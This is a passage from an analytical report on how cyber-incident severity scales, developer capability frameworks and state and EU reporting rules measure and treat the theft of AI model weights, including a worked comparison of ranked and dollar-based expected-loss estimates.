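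The dataset has no weights or sums. A coder reads the public reports on an incident and picks the level, from one to ten, that fits it best. Level one is probing a network and level ten is massive loss of life. Herrmann (2023), in *The Dynamics of Restraint*, describes the levels that matter most here:

- Level two is harassment, propaganda or disruption.
- Level three is the theft of targeted critical information.
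- Level four is widespread intrusion into government, military, economic or critical private networks.
- Level five is damage from which the network can recover.
- Level six is widespread destruction, as in Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme.

No incident in the dataset is above level six.

The theft of one company's weights would be at level three. The coder would mainly have to judge whether the intrusion was widespread enough for level four, so searching several AI companies and finding nothing useful could rank higher than copying the best model from one of them. Herrmann counts 158 incidents already at level three, more than a third of the total. The scale treats them all as equally severe, and the theft of a model could not rank above them however capable the model was.

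### Three or four points out of 15

The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a research project led by the University of Heidelberg, has a larger collection. EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* contains 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024. EuRepoC's *Codebook 1.2* (2023) sets out how coders calculate the intensity of each:

*intensity = (data theft + disruption + hijacking + physical reach + physical duration) × multiplier*

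Each of the five parts is worth up to two points. The multiplier is 1.5 if the incident causes widespread disruption to services that a society critically depends on, and 1 otherwise, so the maximum score is 15. Scores from 1 to 5 are low or moderate, 6 to 10 high, and 11 to 15 very high.

A theft gets two points for hijacking if the thief takes control of a system and misuses it to copy data. Data theft from a company is worth two points if the information is sensitive and one if it isn't, but coders must give one point unless public sources explicitly call it sensitive. The table compares a theft of weights with a ransomware attack.

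| Part of the score | Weights, not called sensitive | Weights, called sensitive | Ransomware that stops a company for two days and takes a sensitive file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Disruption | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Hijacking | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Physical effects | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intensity | 3 | 4 | 6 |

A theft that disrupts nothing can score at most four points. A company's secret price list would score the same four points as its most dangerous model if a newspaper called the list sensitive. Such scores are also ordinary. *Cyber Conflict Briefing* (Rottinger, Hemmelskamp and Zettl-Schabath, 2026) reports an average of 3.13 for the last quarter of 2025 and a historical average of 2.94.

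The score can fall further if nobody can prove what the intruder did. EuRepoC gives one point to intrusions without misuse, a category that made up 10% of incidents in the second quarter of 2026. According to Zettl-Schabath, Rottinger and colleagues (2026) in *Cyber Conflict Briefing*, this category is typical of long-running espionage campaigns and includes cases where the effect on the victim is unclear. A spy who deletes the logs after copying the weights could therefore reduce the recorded intensity from four to one.

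EuRepoC has a separate impact score, which does count money. It adds five marks, each from 1 to 5, for economic loss, organisations affected, countries affected, data taken and time out of action. Taking critical data without leaking or altering it gets 3 for data taken. A quiet theft from one company would probably get 2 for economic loss, the mark the codebook gives as the expected one for most incidents with few victims, and 1 for each of the others. The total would be 8, which counts as low. If coders could establish that the loss was more than $1 billion, the total would be 11, the bottom of the medium range.

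If the thief published the weights, the score for data would rise from 3 to 5. That is sensible, because anyone could then get the model. This is one of the few places in these scales where the score depends on who can use the stolen information.

The low scores are consistent with the scales' purpose. Valeriano and Maness wanted to know whether states were moving towards war in cyberspace, and copying files rarely starts a war. An insurer who used their levels to set premiums would be applying them to a different question.

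### The harms on a longer checklist

The taxonomy by Agrafiotis and colleagues lists the separate harms a theft might cause, which none of the three scales does. It groups them under five themes: physical or digital, economic, psychological, reputational, and social and societal harm. IBM's four cost headings cover much of the economic theme and some of the reputational one, but omit psychological harm and most harm to society.

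The two missing themes raise questions about stolen model weights that a cost survey would not cover. One is whether the remaining engineers still trust one another enough to share their work, if the thief was an employee. Another is whether someone could use the model to attack a hospital or an electricity network that has never dealt with the company. The physical theme also matters because an attack planned with the model could hurt people.

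The taxonomy's approach also suits espionage. Agrafiotis and colleagues recommend that an organisation start with its assets, link each one to the harms that could follow, then measure those harms and choose protections. An organisation is more likely to identify the main danger by asking what could follow from the theft of the weights than by starting with last year's breaches.

But the taxonomy came from published research, news articles and databases of reported incidents. Its four case studies were two attacks on Sony and the breaches at JPMorgan and the dating site Ashley Madison. All four became public and involved personal data, so they are little help in understanding how harm spreads from a theft that nobody announces. A checklist also doesn't show how severe each harm is, so a tick beside "societal harm" could mean an afternoon's inconvenience or an epidemic.

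### Security levels based on capability

Several AI developers have adopted scales that do respond to what a model can do. Their safety frameworks describe dangerous capabilities, and the developer tests each new model for them. If a model reaches a threshold, the developer is supposed to guard its weights more closely. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in the version of September 2025, recommends security levels that RAND defined in its 2024 report on protecting weights. Three of its thresholds show the principle:

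| What the model can do | Recommended level | Thieves the level should stop |
|---|---|---|
| Give significant help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear attack | 2 | Professional hackers making an opportunistic attempt |
| Substantially speed up AI research | 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| Do all the work of an AI research team | 4 | Leading state agencies in their routine operations |

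The table does not include training costs, so a model that cost $20 million to train and could help with a biological attack would get more protection than a $300 million model with no dangerous abilities.

Help with a weapon of mass destruction requires only level 2, possibly because a state able to defeat stronger security is also likely to have scientists who don't need the model's help. Amateurs and small groups would gain the most from it, and level 2 would stop many of them. But a state that steals the weights can leak them or lose them to another thief, which weakens this reasoning.

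These frameworks count harm to people outside the company, which most of the dollar measures leave out. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, for example, covers severe harm, which it defines as either the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

Harm of that size can dominate an estimate even if it is very unlikely. Suppose an attack planned with a stolen model would do $1 trillion of harm, and the theft raises the chance of such an attack by one in 10,000. The average harm to third parties is then $100 million, while the criminal gang in the earlier example gained only $5 million from the same model. The average falls to $10 million if the increase in risk is one in 100,000 and rises to $1 billion if it is one in 1,000. Nobody has the data to choose between these figures, which is a good reason to set a threshold instead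 of calculating a price.

A capability threshold can justify stronger security without proof that harm will happen. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4, including better security for its weights, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A company that waited for a measurable loss would have had no reason to act. Anthropic did not design these protections to stop the most sophisticated state attackers, though.

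The developers choose the thresholds and usually run the tests. Strong security costs money and slows researchers down, so a developer has some incentive to conclude that a model falls just below a threshold. The thresholds are also based on what a model can do, not on how much stealing it would add to what the thief can already do, which may be little if an equally capable model is free to download.

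### When a developer has to report stolen weights

California and New York have passed laws on the risks of frontier models, but neither requires developers to report every theft of weights. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Accessing a frontier model's weights or copying them out of the developer's systems without authorisation counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury.

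New York's legislature first chose a broader test. The RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 covered the theft of model weights if the theft provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments with legislators. The amended version, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, closely follows California's definition.

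The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, is stricter.

| Rule | Must the developer report a theft of weights? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Only if death or injury results | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act as first passed | If it showed an increased risk of critical harm | 72 hours |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Only if death or injury results | 72 hours |
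| EU code of practice | Yes, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |

A Californian company that has signed the code could therefore have to tell officials in Brussels about a theft that SB 53 does not require it to report to California.

The injury test keeps minor incidents out of the state's files, and it is easier to apply than a judgement about increased risk. But it makes a theft of model weights reportable only after the theft has led to an injury, which is too late. A thief who runs the model privately leaves no record on the developer's computers. If someone uses the model to plan an attack a year later, the developer may never learn of the connection, or that the theft has become reportable. If officials heard about the theft at once, they could warn likely targets.

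Both state laws require large developers to publish how they protect their weights, which helps in judging whether their security is adequate. But a dataset built from reports under these laws would not include a quiet theft until it had hurt someone, so a severity estimate based on that dataset would understate the damage done by espionage, as the breach databases do.

### Ranks in an expected-loss sum

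A rank shows which of two incidents is worse but not how much worse, so multiplying it by a probability gives a meaningless result. Suppose the sensor company's analysts grade a lost laptop 1 and the theft of the design archive 5. The company loses four laptops a year, and the theft has a 2% yearly chance:

*laptops: 4 × 1 = 4*

*design archive: 0.02 × 5 = 0.1*

The lost laptops together now look 40 times as important as the theft, because the theft is counted as only five times as harmful as one laptop. In dollars, the theft did 10,000 times as much harm as one lost laptop, which makes it 50 times as important as all the laptops together.

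The analysts could fix this by deciding that each level is a fixed number of times worse than the one below. If a level 1 incident costs $50,000, the choice of that number determines the answer:

| Each level is worse by a factor of | Harm at level 5 | Expected yearly loss from the theft | Expected yearly loss from laptops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $4 million | $81,000 | $200,000 |
| 5 | $31 million | $625,000 | $200,000 |
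| 10 | $500 million | $10 million | $200,000 |

The theft becomes the bigger risk once the factor is above about 3.8. An analyst who can defend a factor of five or more can rank espionage first without an exact price, which is an advantage over the other measures. But the factor is still a rough price, and none of the three incident scales provides one.

Averaging ranks can also hide differences in harm, because it treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 5 to 6, although the second may involve far more harm. EuRepoC's *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* (2026) reports that the average intensity of operations against European targets fell from 2.8 to 2.6, but cautions that this does not mean attackers were attempting less systemic disruption.

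Ranks work better for decisions that don't require addition. If two secrets are equally likely to be stolen and cost the same to protect, the company should protect the higher-ranked one first. A rule requiring a certain level of security for every model above a certain capability also works without arithmetic.

### Agreement and exaggeration

Clear coding rules help people give the same incident the same score. EuRepoC has specialists in politics, law and technology review its data. For the dyadic dataset, several people collected incidents, and the coding was then checked for consistency. But coders can agree on a wrong score. Two coders who follow EuRepoC's rules perfectly will both give the dangerous model and the price list four points each.

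The frameworks based on capability are built around a better question, but their criteria are less precise. Graders have more room to disagree about whether a model gives "significant help" with a weapon than about whether an incident caused "disruption for more than 24 hours". Having several teams grade the same models independently would show how much they disagree.

Fixed scales limit how far anyone can exaggerate. A company that calls its stolen files priceless can add one point to EuRepoC's intensity score, but the same claim could add billions to an estimate in dollars. Valeriano and Maness (2018), in *How We Stopped Worrying about Cyber Doom and Started Collecting Data*, argue that careful records are needed to counter inflated threats. Their example is the security company Norse's popular online map of cyberattacks. The US Defense Intelligence Agency shared the map in 2017 as though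 it showed attacks in progress, but it showed activity, probably automated, against decoy computers.

The same limit can also make a score too low, because a company that doesn't want to call its stolen files sensitive can avoid a point by saying nothing.

Setting the levels in advance does not prevent inflated grades if the people who apply them have a reason to aim high. Officials may be blamed for a leak if they classify a document too low, but they rarely suffer for classifying it too high. In 2004 Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon official responsible for security, told Congress that perhaps half of classified information was overclassified. The executive order tells officials to choose the lower level when in doubt, but this correction depends on the same officials admitting their doubt. AI developers have the opposite incentive, because a high grade obliges them to pay for more security.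 Outside testers with no stake in the result would be better placed to grade a model, provided they do it before anyone steals it.
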